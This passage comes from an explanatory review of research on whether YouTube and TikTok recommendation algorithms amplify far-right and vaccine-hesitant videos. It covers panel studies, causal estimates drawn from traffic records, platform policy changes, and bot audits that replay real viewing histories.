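They also looked at the page each person had open just before a far-right video. It was an outside website 41% of the time, another YouTube video 36% and the YouTube homepage 8%. If only the last two can lead directly to a recommended video, recommendations account for at most 44% of far-right views. The maximum for mainstream left-leaning videos is 51%.

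Finally, they examined sessions of 20 or more videos. Far-right videos were spread almost evenly through these sessions, with slightly more near the start. If each recommendation were a little more extreme than the last, far-right videos should have been more common toward the end.

The session test is good evidence against a rabbit hole within a single session. It could easily miss a slower change, in which a video watched on Monday alters the homepage on Thursday. The referral figures also have a weakness, since an outside website can be Facebook or Twitter, where another recommender may have shown the viewer the link.

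Chen and colleagues, who could check the recommendations directly, followed participants for a median of 133 days in the second half of 2020. Participants watched few videos from extremist channels or from "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. Just 0.6% of participants, roughly seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Most views of both kinds of channel came from people who already subscribed to at least one similar channel.

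To count rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues set four conditions and applied them one after another:

| Condition added at each step | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
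| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The 0.01% and the 3% describe the same events, though a sceptic of the rabbit-hole charge would quote the first and a critic the second. Most American adults use YouTube, so 3% would be several million people, although one such click is far from a conversion. Chen and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound, partly because the extension did not cover phones. They also began recording after YouTube's 2019 changes, so they can't say how common such clicks were when critics first made the charge.

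### How much of a TikTok feed follows from past behaviour

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the histories that Zannettou's team had collected to estimate how much of a user's feed is personalized. They studied 220 donors with at least 1,000 videos each and labelled a video as personalized if it had certain kinds of link to the user's earlier activity. For instance, a video qualified if it shared a hashtag with one of the last 50 videos and the user had liked that earlier video or watched it to the end.

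Such links also arise by chance, because popular hashtags appear on so many videos. Vombatkere and colleagues therefore shuffled videos between users and found that 20% of the shuffled videos still counted as personalized. The figure was 31% for bots that watched and liked at random, and a little over 50% for real users. Allowing for chance matches, they concluded that 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos were recommended because of the user's interests.

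At least half of the TikTok feed has no visible link to anything the user did. Some of these videos come from TikTok trying out new subjects, and a user who never showed an interest in vaccines could come across a first vaccine-hesitant video that way. Others may reflect personalization that hashtags don't capture.

Vombatkere and colleagues also report that liking videos and following creators are the main drivers of personalization. The quarter of users with the most personalized feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the least personalized quarter. The link with liking is partly circular, because the method could count a video as personalized if it resembled one the user had liked, so users who liked more videos gave it more chances to find a match.

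How much of each video the same donors watched is another measure of how well the feed matched what they wanted. They watched only 45% of videos to the end and skipped 24% before a fifth of the running time had passed. Zannettou and colleagues expected the share watched to the end to rise as TikTok learned each user's taste, but it stayed about the same for 120 days. The number of videos watched per day roughly doubled over the first 80 days. If 2% of a donor's feed were hesitant videos throughout, she would have seen about twice as many of them per day by day 80, even if her taste had not changed.

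A newer analysis by The Washington Post found that videos about mental health were harder to get rid of than videos about cats or politics. *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) describes the analysis, which used nearly 900 of the histories the Post collected from more than 1,100 American volunteers. For each video, the Post compared how many videos on the same topic the user had seen among the previous 50 and the next 50, separating videos the user had watched from those they had skipped. Undoing the effect of one full viewing took an average of 2.2 skips for mental health and 1.3 for cats or politics.

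This suggests that a feed can keep showing a topic after the user has lost interest. Amy Russell, one of the donors, told the Post that videos about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had led her to a useful diagnosis, but that she then couldn't get them off her feed. About one in 11 videos in her feed concerned mental health, though she wanted cat videos. TikTok replied that the method was incomplete and did not "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works".

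The estimate is observational. People who finish a video about ADHD may also like it, search for the topic or follow its creator that evening, and the comparison attributes what follows to the viewing alone. The missing records of "Not Interested" also matter, since Kaplan's cloned bots got far fewer cooking videos after using that button than after skipping. Neither this analysis nor the earlier TikTok studies singled out vaccine videos, so it is unknown whether results for vaccines would be closer to those for mental health or for cats.

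### Did the viewers already hold these views?

In the panels, a few people do most of the viewing of fringe content, and they held sympathetic views beforehand. People who doubt that recommenders do much harm often infer that these viewers would have looked for the videos anyway, and that the recommender therefore only reflects what they want.

For politics, there is good evidence that people held their views before the recorded viewing. Chen and colleagues had survey measures of hostile sexism from 2018, two years before they recorded viewing. Their model predicts 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels for someone at the bottom of that scale and 383 minutes for someone at the top, though with a wide margin of error. For vaccines the evidence is weaker, since earlier attitudes barely predicted whether Guess's respondents would open a skeptical page.

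But earlier recommendations may have influenced attitudes that predate the study, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could be true of their participants' attitudes in 2018. Participants' racial resentment scores in 2018 and 2020 had a correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean that everyone kept the same place in the ranking). Few people therefore changed much in those two years, but the correlation is not evidence of how their attitudes first formed.

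A person's views also don't determine how much they would watch. A father who distrusts vaccines might look up two vaccine-hesitant videos a month on his own but watch eight with recommendations, and a survey taken the year before would have classed him as hesitant in both cases.

Chen's data suggest that recommenders mostly act on people who already watch alternative or extremist channels. When someone was watching an alternative channel, 50.3% of the recommendations led to other alternative or extremist videos, as did 53.7% of the recommendations viewers followed. These viewers chose such videos in almost the same proportion as YouTube offered them. They may have clicked with little preference, so that the recommendations determined the mix, or the recommendations may already have matched their taste. For viewers of extremist channels, 54.3% of recommendations led to such videos, but 73.8%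 of those they followed did. Their own preference clearly added something to what YouTube gave them.

Averages can also hide a small group of people whom recommendations did change. Suppose a recommender turns one user in 1,000 against vaccines. Across the United States, that would be a few hundred thousand people. Chen's 1,181 participants would include about one such person on average, with nearly a one in three chance of including none. Hosseinmardi's panel would include about 300, but it has no attitude surveys to identify them and no record of what YouTube recommended.

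These panels therefore support the limited claim that, in the years they cover, recommendations were not the main way people without sympathetic views reached fringe political channels. They don't establish that people with such views would have watched as much without recommendations, which would have to be true if recommendations reflect opinion rather than amplify it.

### The amplification paradox

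Bots that watch enough videos on one side of a subject are recommended more of them, as Tomlein's were after 40 anti-vaccine videos. But panel studies, which track what real people watch, find that recommendations account for little of the viewing of fringe content. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues named this the "amplification paradox", the puzzle of why, if the algorithm favours extreme content, it isn't driving people to watch it.

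The two methods give different results partly because they cover different kinds of viewers. Tomlein's bots had long anti-vaccine viewing histories, while almost nobody in Guess's panel opened more than one skeptical page in a month. A recommender could respond strongly to a history like the bots' without much affecting total viewing, because few people have one. Chen's study found both patterns in the same data, since YouTube offered plenty of alternative videos to people already watching them and very few to everyone else.

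Horta Ribeiro and colleagues explain the rest with their simulation of random clickers and users who follow their tastes. It contains 600 users, arranged from left to right, and 600 items on five topics. The most extreme topics are also the most niche, with a high value to a few users and almost none to the rest. The recommender knows nothing about politics. For each user it finds the ten others with the most similar histories and scores every item the user hasn't yet seen:

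score = (combined similarity of the neighbours who chose the item) ÷ (combined similarity of all ten neighbours)

If the ten are equally similar and three of them chose an item, that item scores 0.3. The user then gets a list of 20 items and picks one.

To imitate an audit, the researchers gave a simulated new user one far-right item and had it pick at random from each list of recommendations. The far-right share of its recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps, while far-right items made up 12.5% of the catalogue. This is probably because fans of a niche topic choose many of the same few items. Each time the simulated user picks one of those items, its history becomes more like theirs, and the system ranks their other favourites higher in its list.

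Users who choose by taste don't drift like this. A centrist usually passes over a far-right item, so it doesn't enter their history and the recommender keeps matching them with other centrists. Even users who began with a far-right item did not choose more far-right material than they would have picked from the whole catalogue. Blind clicking reveals a tendency in the recommender that people with preferences mostly don't follow. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that audits are of limited use for measuring rabbit holes unless the bots choose as real people do.

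They call their model an "existence proof", meaning it shows how both sets of findings could be true, not that YouTube works this way. They tried one set of parameters. More importantly, users' tastes never change in the model, so recommendations can't persuade anyone. The model reconciles the audits with the panels by assuming that earlier recommendations didn't create the demand.

The model's reassuring result also depends on fringe content having little appeal for most people, which is plausible for far-right politics but doubtful for vaccine testimonials. A mother's account of her son falling ill may hold the attention of many parents who have no settled opinion, and Basch and colleagues found that most of the top videos on vaccine safety discouraged vaccination. If vaccine-hesitant videos appeal widely, ordinary viewers won't reliably skip them, and the result may not hold for vaccines.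 Chen's extension would be a good way to test this, because it records both the videos YouTube recommends and the ones people click. With enough parents of young children, researchers could measure how often those with no history of watching hesitant videos choose one when YouTube offers it.

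## Estimating the recommender's effect from traffic records

Chen's browser extension could show which vaccine-hesitant videos YouTube offered a parent and which ones she clicked, but not whether she would have found them without the recommendations. Researchers have tried to answer that question with ordinary traffic records. Some look for days when interest in one item jumps while interest in an item recommended alongside it stays flat. Others compare traffic before and after a company changes its recommender.

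### Why clicks overstate the effect

Suppose 1,000 people watch a mother's testimonial about a vaccine, and 100 of them click on a second testimonial that YouTube recommends beside it. The naive click rate is 10%, but some of those 100 clicks came from people who would have searched for the second video anyway. Sharma and colleagues call such clicks "convenience clicks" because the recommendation only saved the user effort. The rest are causal clicks, and only those are evidence of amplification.

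Correlated demand is hard to avoid because recommenders select for it. Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" list shows products that the same people tend to want.

A sudden burst of outside attention to one item doesn't necessarily isolate the recommender's effect, because it can also raise interest in the item recommended with it. In January 2013 the writer George Saunders promoted his book *Tenth of December* on the television show The Colbert Report. Many people then visited the book's Amazon page, and some clicked through to his older books. Crediting the recommender with those clicks assumes that the show made viewers curious about only one of his books.

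### The shock estimator

Sharma and colleagues' solution is to use only those bursts, or shocks, in which the neighbour's direct visits stay flat. Direct visits are those that come through search or browsing and not through the recommendation. For one video and one recommended neighbour, the clicks on a given day are:

r = ρ × (v − v′) + σ × v′

Here v is the number of visits to the first video, and r is the number of clicks from it to the neighbour. v′ is the number of visitors who might have gone on to the neighbour without a recommendation, and σ is the rate at which they do. The first term counts causal clicks and the second counts convenience clicks. The aim is to find ρ, the rate at which everyone else clicks because of the recommendation, but nobody can observe v′.

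If the neighbour's direct visits don't change during the shock, demand for it has probably not changed either, so v′ is the same on both days. Subtracting the equation for an ordinary day from the equation for the day of the shock then cancels every term that contains v′:

change in r = ρ × (change in v), so ρ = (change in r) ÷ (change in v)

Suppose a popular blog links to the first testimonial:

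| | Ordinary day | Day of the shock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the first video | 1,000 | 6,000 | +5,000 |
| Clicks from it to the neighbour | 100 | 350 | +250 |
| Direct visits to the neighbour | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The causal rate is 250 ÷ 5,000, or 5%, half the naive rate of 10%. At that rate, the recommendation caused at most 50 of the 100 clicks on the ordinary day. The true number could be lower, because the 5% should apply only to visitors who would not have gone on to the neighbour anyway. If 200 of the 1,000 visitors were likely to go there anyway, the recommendation caused 40 clicks (5% of 800), and the other 60 came from people who would have gone there without it and clicked for convenience.

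The 5% is what statisticians call a local effect, meaning it describes the people whom the blog sent. If they were mostly curious strangers, a worried parent who comes across the same testimonial might respond quite differently.

### What the method found on Amazon

Sharma and colleagues used browsing records from September 2013 to May 2014 for 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history. Amazon's page addresses contained a code that showed whether a visitor had come from a search, a recommendation or elsewhere, so the researchers could count direct visits separately.

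They defined a shock as a day on which a product's visits were at least five times each of its median daily visits, the previous day's visits and the previous week's average. They found 4,774 shocks to 4,126 products. To check that demand for the neighbours was steady, they required a neighbour's direct visits to vary by no more than 30% of the jump in visits to the shocked product. About 90% of the shocks passed.

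The causal click rate was about 3%. By this estimate, at least 75% of the clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations, so if the result held across the site, recommendations caused roughly 8% of all visits. In a randomized experiment with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site, recommendations increased page views per user by 5% to 9%. The two figures come from different sites, but their similarity gives some reassurance that the method works.

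The rule for steady demand would need to be stricter for popular videos. In the invented example, the neighbour's direct visits could rise from 400 to 1,900 and still count as steady, because the rule would allow them to vary by 1,500. This mattered less on Amazon, where most shocks involved fewer than 100 visits. But a stricter rule would also skew the sample towards neighbours that few people want, which attract fewer clicks.

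The 75% figure probably would not hold for YouTube. Sharma and colleagues expect that shoppers would search more if Amazon removed all its recommendations, because people who want a winter hat will usually look for one. People often watch videos to pass the time, so someone who finishes a testimonial and sees no suggestions may just close the page. In that case, YouTube's recommendations would cause a larger share of the views that come through them.

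### The split-door criterion

Large shocks are rare, and the products that have them are unusually popular. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016) showed in *Split-Door Criterion* how to use ordinary ups and downs in traffic instead. They split visits to the recommended product into those that came through the recommendation and those that came directly. Then they checked, over 15 days, whether the direct visits were independent of visits to the product whose page recommended it. They discarded the pair if the two rose and fell together, and otherwise treated the plain click rate as causal.

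Suppose a doctor's talk about measles gets between 500 and 3,000 visits a day, and direct visits to a testimonial recommended to its viewers rise and fall on different days. Then whatever brings people to the talk is not also making them look for the testimonial, so if 2% of the talk's viewers click on the testimonial, the recommendation caused those clicks.

The method depends mainly on an assumption called connectedness. Any hidden influence that raises both visits to the first product and clicks on the recommendation must also raise direct visits to the recommended product, because otherwise the method would not detect it. No test of the data can confirm this, though it is plausible for Amazon, where a person who wants a book can easily search for it. The method also assumes that hidden influences don't cancel each other out exactly, which is much more likely to be true.

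Two products can also look independent only because 15 days is too short to reveal a connection. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only the pairs with the least sign of a connection, a little over 7,000 out of more than 114,000. Using their formula, they estimated that no more than about 15% of these were invalid. A looser threshold would have kept over 20,000 pairs, but they expected about one in five of those to be invalid. Invalid pairs probably make the recommender look more influential than it is, because they add some convenience clicks back into the estimate.

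The causal click rate was 2.6%, compared with a naive rate of 9.6%. Depending on the type of product, 50% to 80% of the clicks would have happened without recommendations. The paper also says that click rates overstate the effect by 50% to 80%, which makes the error sound smaller than it is. The naive rate is twice the causal rate if 50% of clicks would have happened anyway, and five times the causal rate if 80% would have.

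Both Amazon studies used the same browsing records, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. It does show that the result was not limited to products with sudden shocks.

### Do the conditions hold for vaccine videos?

News about vaccines tends to raise interest in both sides at once. After a measles outbreak, a parent may look up a paediatrician's talk and, an hour later, a story about side effects. Direct visits to both videos rise, so either method would exclude the pair. Both methods would therefore exclude most of the data from outbreaks, when the recommender's influence matters most.

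There is some evidence from online discussion that good news about vaccination also gives its opponents more to talk about. *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out* examined 266,840 Reddit posts from 2020. Discussion of vaccine misinformation apparently followed the news, increasing after Pfizer announced that its vaccine was 90% effective and decreasing after Johnson & Johnson paused its trials. The study covers posts rather than views, but a researcher who assumed that Pfizer's announcement affected traffic only to favourable videos would probably be wrong.

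The methods would work better when the first video has nothing to do with vaccines. If a celebrity shares a cooking video and YouTube recommends a vaccine-hesitant video beside it, the new visitors have no particular reason to want the second video, so the recommendation would cause most of their clicks on it. The methods are therefore better suited to testing whether recommendations introduce people to hesitant videos than to measuring how much more of them existing viewers watch because of recommendations.

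Connectedness is also less plausible for videos than for books. A Saunders fan wants a particular title, but a viewer who has just finished one mother's testimonial may want another like it without having a specific video in mind. That interest would lead her to click on a recommended testimonial, but might never lead her to visit that video directly. Without the recommendation, she might have searched for "vaccine injury stories" and watched a different one. In that case, the recommendation changed which video she watched but not how many vaccine-hesitant videos she watched. A study of vaccine videos would therefore need to count direct visits to all similar videos together.

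These methods also do not suit TikTok's For You feed, which has no list of neighbours and may have too few direct visits to use as a check on demand.

The biggest practical obstacle is that public YouTube data don't show how viewers reached a video. Tizzani and Mejova collected daily engagement figures for 7,213 vaccine-related videos between November 2024 and May 2025. Such records can show a sudden burst of attention, but not where it came from. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, note that YouTube gives creators data on engagement with their own videos, which some would be reluctant to share. A cooperating hospital could supply figures for its own talk, but the method also needs the number of direct visits to the neighbouring video, which the hospital doesn't have if that video is a testimonial on an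 anti-vaccine channel.

*Estimating Attention Flow in Online Video Networks (2019)* tried to infer how viewers move between videos from public data, combining YouTube's recommendation links among 60,740 music videos with nine weeks of daily views. A core of 23.1% of the videos, mostly recommended beside one another, received 82.6% of the views. A model that used the links predicted a video's popularity better than models that ignored them. This improvement could have arisen because recommendations sent viewers from one video to the next, or because fans of a singer watched all her videos and YouTube linked them for that reason.

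### YouTube's 2019 change

A change to a platform's recommender may create a natural experiment. YouTube's January 2019 decision to recommend fewer "borderline" videos is especially useful because the videos stayed on the site. Removing videos changes the supply as well as the recommendations, which makes the recommender's effect harder to isolate.

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, checked whether YouTube's recommendations really changed. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels. Without signing in, they collected the first 20 recommendations beside each video and kept the 1,000 videos recommended most often that day. A program then estimated how likely each of these was to promote a conspiracy theory. On a test set, 78% of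 the videos the program marked as conspiratorial were correctly marked, and it found 86% of all the conspiratorial videos.

Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of the recommendations at their peak in late 2018 and about 3% in early June 2019. Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos and found that the share had risen again by early 2020, to 40% below its level at the time of the announcement.

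The peak came shortly before the announcement, so if a few big stories had caused a boom in conspiracy videos, their share would have fallen somewhat even without a deliberate change. Individual channels provide stronger evidence of such a change. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards, a drop that is hard to explain by fading interest.

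Faddoul and colleagues credit YouTube with filtering out claims that vaccines cause autism. Their evidence for this is weaker because they started from news channels and kept only the most recommended videos, which would rarely have included those from a small anti-vaccine channel. In February 2019, BuzzFeed News started from searches about vaccinating children instead, and some of these searches led to anti-vaccine videos every time.

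Buntain and colleagues asked whether the change also affected how often people shared such videos elsewhere. They counted links to YouTube in a sample of 827 million tweets and in 79 million Reddit posts from October 2018 to May 2019. Their method, an interrupted time series, fits a trend to the period before a change, projects it forward and compares the projection with what happened. The model allowed for the total number of YouTube links each day and for how often people had shared that kind of video the day before. It then estimated an immediate jump and a gradual change after January 25:

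| Type of video | Links on Twitter | Links on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy videos on Faddoul's list | Fell about 0.8% a day | Fell about 0.6% a day |
| All videos from politically extreme channels | Fell about 0.4% a day | Fell about 0.3% a day |
| All videos from conspiracy channels | No clear change | Jumped about 16% |
| Mainstream news (the control group) | Rose about 0.2% a day | Jumped about 10%, then rose 0.1% a day |

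If the change caused the fall, that suggests recommendations had been bringing these videos viewers who then shared them. Buntain and colleagues are cautious about drawing this conclusion and give good reasons. They measured shares, not views, and YouTube doesn't disclose which videos it stopped recommending or when. The mainstream news videos may also have been a poor control group, because YouTube could have been recommending them in place of the demoted videos. Their rise would then be part of the effect, and comparing the two groups would exaggerate the fall.

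Buntain and colleagues cite a report that videos from the politically extreme channels fell from 7.8% of recommendations in early February to 0.4% in the second half of the month. Sharing of those videos didn't clearly drop until mid-May, later than one would expect if recommendations had been driving the sharing.

Another possible cause of the fall on Twitter is that YouTube, a week after the announcement, removed a feature that let creators automatically tweet their new videos. The share of tweets with a YouTube link was about a third lower after January 25 than before. Buntain and colleagues adjusted for this by measuring each group as a share of all YouTube links, which works only if all kinds of channels had used the feature equally. Its removal can't explain the similar fall on Reddit, though.

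Some of the fall may come from how the list of conspiracy videos was compiled. It includes only videos that YouTube was recommending often, and YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos from April 2019, so fewer new ones joined the list. People probably share most videos soon after they appear, so links to the listed videos could have declined even if people were sharing as many conspiracy videos as ever. The figures for conspiracy channels, which include uploads that never made the list, show no such decline. Buntain and colleagues explain those figures differently, suggesting that the channels may have toned down their videos or that YouTube may have replaced the demoted videos with milder ones from the same channels.

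Buntain and colleagues left out public-health misinformation for lack of data. A vaccine version of their study would also have to account for the measles outbreak, which put vaccines in the news in the same weeks as YouTube's change. Comparing countries might help, because YouTube introduced the change in the United States first. Researchers could compare American and British views of the same vaccine video during the same weeks. YouTube would have to supply the views by country, since its public counts give only a total.

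### Rules on vaccine content

Studies of platforms' vaccine rules often compare figures from before and after a rule. *The Reliability and Quality of YouTube Videos* found misinformation in only two of the COVID-19 vaccine videos reviewed (4.2%), far less than in studies from the spring of 2020. The paper says this is probably due to the policy YouTube introduced in October 2020. But the earlier studies used different samples and came out before any COVID-19 vaccine was available.

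Comparisons over longer periods have the same weakness. Ng and colleagues list studies in which the share of YouTube vaccine videos with a negative view rose from 32% in 2007 to 51.7% in 2012. Later results differ widely, from 65.5% in Basch and colleagues' study to 19.98% in Abul-Fottouh and colleagues', and Ng and colleagues suggest that YouTube's policies could explain the difference. But the later samples are too different to compare.

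Tomlein and colleagues made a fairer comparison by reusing much of the design of Hussein's 2019 audit. The results had become worse for vaccines but somewhat better for conspiracy theories about the moon landing and aircraft trails. Two points in time are too few, though, to separate changes in the software from changes in the supply of videos.

Daily records are better, but they need to cover enough time before and after a change. *Characterizing Vaccination Movements on YouTube in the United States and Brazil (2022)* tracked which vaccine videos disappeared between May 30 and October 3, 2021. YouTube extended its ban to all approved vaccines on September 29, so the records include only a few days under the new rule. They also combine videos that YouTube removed with those that creators took down.

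The most thorough studies of rules on vaccine content concern other platforms. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022) analysed about a million posts from 488 public pages and groups. After Facebook began removing vaccine misinformation in late 2020, the number of posts fell 51% below the projected trend on anti-vaccine pages and 63% below it in anti-vaccine groups. Reactions, comments and shares fell less on the pages and repeatedly returned to the projected level. In the groups, they rose to 52% above that level.

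Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that users went looking for anti-vaccine content after Facebook removed some of it. This would support the idea that platforms reflect demand, but the inference has two weaknesses. Facebook's ranking could have promoted the remaining posts, because they drew more of the reactions that its news feed reportedly favoured, such as "love" and "sad". The study also projected engagement from data that predate the public rollout of COVID-19 vaccines. Interest in vaccines would have risen sharply in 2021 under any rules, so engagement that matched that projection could still be lower than it would have been without the removals.

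The same problem affects a study of Twitter. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, followed more than 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022. Vaccine-skeptical communities grew from about 25% of the tweets to about 60% while Twitter was removing posts and accounts. The researchers compared these communities with others that promoted vaccines. The difference measures the effect of Twitter's rules only if the vaccine rollout and the attack on the US Capitol affected both sides equally. The researchers doubt this, so they avoid causal language. The rules did not stop the growth of vaccine-skeptical tweeting, though it might have grown even faster without them.

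Researchers can also test the effect of ending a rule. On November 23, 2022, Twitter (now X) stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy. In *Auditing the impact of social media’s policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the seven days before the change with the seven days after. The odds that a vaccine tweet was anti-vaccine rose by 60%. If 20% of vaccine tweets had been anti-vaccine before, about 29% would have been afterwards.

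A two-week window leaves little time for slow changes to affect the result, but a single news story could. The mix of topics gives some reason for doubt. Worries about health effects made up a larger share of the anti-vaccine tweets, and conspiracy theories a smaller one. If people had been holding back banned claims, one might have expected conspiracy theories to gain the most.

When only YouTube acts against a video, viewers can still reach it through other platforms. Buntain and colleagues describe *Plandemic*, an anti-vaccine video that spread on Twitter in early May 2020. Tweets linking to the original stopped soon after YouTube removed it, but for the rest of the month people kept tweeting links to YouTube reposts and to a version on BitChute, a video site with looser rules. In *YouTube COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter*, Axelrod, Harper and Paolillo (2022) studied Twitter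 accounts that had linked to YouTube videos that were later deleted. Most of the vaccine messages these accounts shared in 2021 still opposed vaccination. Because the accounts were selected for their history of sharing suspect videos, we can infer little about ordinary viewers from them. They do show that some of the demand for such videos doesn't depend on YouTube's recommendations.

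## Replaying real viewing histories with bots

Traffic records show how often people watched a video, but not what YouTube would have recommended to them next. Bots can record those recommendations, but auditors usually give them invented viewing histories, such as 40 anti-vaccine videos in a row, that few real viewers share. Hosseinmardi and colleagues instead trained bots on real people's viewing histories, then had some of the bots, which they call "counterfactual bots", follow only YouTube's recommendations. They studied politics, and their results apply to YouTube on desktop computers after the company's 2019 changes.

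### How the experiment works

The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen logged between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, and the researchers drew 24,871 runs of 120 consecutive videos from their records. They gave each video the political score of its channel, negative for left-leaning and positive for right-leaning. Scores averaged zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.08. "Far right" meant a score more than two standard deviations above the average.

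Only about 1% of the histories contained heavy far-right viewing, so a random sample of 125 would have included one or two. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore chose 93 far-right histories (35 with a low share of far-right videos, 41 medium and 17 high) and 32 centrist ones. They sorted the histories by the first 60 videos alone, so that what people watched afterwards didn't affect the selection.

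For each of the 125 histories, the experiment ran as follows:

1. Four bots, each signed in to a Google account, played the person's first 60 videos. They watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, and halved the pauses too.
2. One bot, the control, went on to play the next 60 videos in the person's history.
3. The other three picked their next 60 videos from what YouTube offered. The "up next" bot always took the first video in the sidebar, another took a random one from the first 30 in the sidebar, and the last took a random one from the first 15 on the homepage.
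4. Because identical accounts don't get identical recommendations, the researchers repeated the procedure, 2.61 times per history on average. That produced 1,304 runs of 120 videos.

All four bots looked the same to YouTube after step 1, so any difference in what they watched afterwards comes from how they chose. The researchers define the viewer's preference as that difference:

preference = (slant of what the person watched) − (slant of what the recommendation-only bot watched)

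Suppose a man's next 60 videos have an average score of 0.15, and the "up next" bot trained on his history averages 0.05. His preference is the difference, 0.10, meaning that he went further right than the recommendations would have taken him. If the bot had averaged 0.20, his preference would be −0.05, meaning that the recommendations would have taken him further right than he went himself.

### What the bots watched

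The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in the history. Hosseinmardi and colleagues fitted a model to the gap:

| How the bot chose | Starting gap in the model | Added gap per far-right video in the first 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Random from sidebar | 0.016 | 0.003 |
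| Random from homepage | 0.047 | 0.002 |

The researchers treat the starting gaps as confirmation that recommendations moderate viewing. Those figures are a little misleading, because they describe a history with no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos, which hardly anyone has. The last column is more useful, and shows that 20 far-right videos among the first 60 widen the gap by 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. The model explains only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap, so individual videos differed a lot from the pattern.

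The gap did not change as the bots watched more videos, which counts against a rabbit hole effect over 60 videos. The results were similar for bots that replayed far-left histories, and for far-right bots that also subscribed to the person's three most visited channels.

The experiment also helped to explain a finding from Hosseinmardi and colleagues' earlier panel study, that people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession tended to watch more of them later. The recommender might have overreacted to the burst, or the viewers' interest might have grown. Bots that copied such bursts and then followed recommendations watched fewer far-right videos than the real viewers did, and the gap widened over time. Viewers' growing interest is therefore the more likely explanation.

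In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from one of 44 heavy far-right histories and then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of a centrist, however long the far-right history was. The homepage's average slant also became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos were still appearing after 90, and the longer history made them linger.

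The sidebar's quick change may again be due in large part to the videos that were playing, so the homepage is the better test of whether YouTube's system stops recommending videos that match an old interest. On the homepage it gradually does, as it did for Tomlein's bots.

### The argument in premises

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing on YouTube since 2019 mostly reflects individual preferences, with recommendations playing "if anything, a moderating role". To get there from the gap between the bots, one has to accept roughly these premises:

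1. What a person went on to watch shows what that person wanted.
2. What the recommendation-only bots watched shows where YouTube would have led the same person.
3. A recommender amplifies partisan videos only if following it leads to more partisan viewing than the person's own path.
4. The channel scores measure how partisan the videos were.
5. What is true on average is true of nearly everyone.

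### Real histories already contain recommendations

The control bot replays what a real person watched in 2021 or 2022, when that person was also seeing YouTube's recommendations in the sidebar and on the homepage. Suppose a woman watched 60 videos, 12 of them from far-right channels, and clicked on five of those 12 because YouTube suggested them. The formula would still count all 12 as her own preference.

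A simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* shows how far this kind of baseline can mislead. It has 100 accounts with the same spread of interests, and the ranking software secretly boosts some of them. In each round, users see a ranked list and follow each account on it with a probability of 5%. After 50 rounds, the simulation compares the boosted accounts' exposure in the ranked feed with their exposure in a chronological feed of followed accounts. When the boost in the final rounds is small, the boosted accounts appear to be suppressed, because the followers they gained from the earlier boost count in the baseline as a neutral record of what people wanted.

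Past recommendations could likewise have shaped the viewing histories without being visible in them. This would make viewers' preferences look stronger, and the recommender's effect weaker, than they were. The finding that the bots' recommendations in 2023 were less partisan than the histories would still hold, but it would be weaker evidence that viewers' own preferences produced those histories.

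One way to avoid the problem is to write the viewer's character before creating the account. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* did this on X, where a language model played 14 fixed personas and decided whether to like, follow or ignore each post. No earlier recommendation can have shaped these personas' tastes. However, nobody knows how closely a language model playing a worried mother would match a real worried mother's clicks, whereas a real viewing history records a real person's choices.

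### Whether the bots stand in for the same viewer

The bots ran in early 2023, months after the viewing they copied. Someone who watched campaign videos in October 2022, just before the midterm elections, was compared with a bot choosing from what YouTube offered after the elections. That bot would probably have been shown fewer partisan videos regardless of the recommender's leanings. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not a true field experiment, although they knew of no major change to YouTube's system in the interval.

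They also squeezed several months of viewing into two or three days. They doubt that this changed the recommendations much but can't rule it out. The bots copied only what people did on YouTube, but Google, which owns YouTube, can also track people on other sites. Chouaki and colleagues found only a slight sign that this tracking affects recommendations, so leaving it out is probably a minor flaw.

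The panel's lack of phone data is a bigger limitation. In an interview with Analytics at Wharton (2024), Homa Hosseinmardi said that the findings could not be blindly applied to mobile viewing, and that getting real viewing histories from phones was also a challenge.

### Recommendations only, or no recommendations

The bots are weakest as a test of amplification, because none of the four shows what the same person would have watched without the recommender. Hosseinmardi explained in the same interview that only the platforms could provide an environment without the algorithm. Her team therefore kept the recommender and removed the viewer's choices instead.

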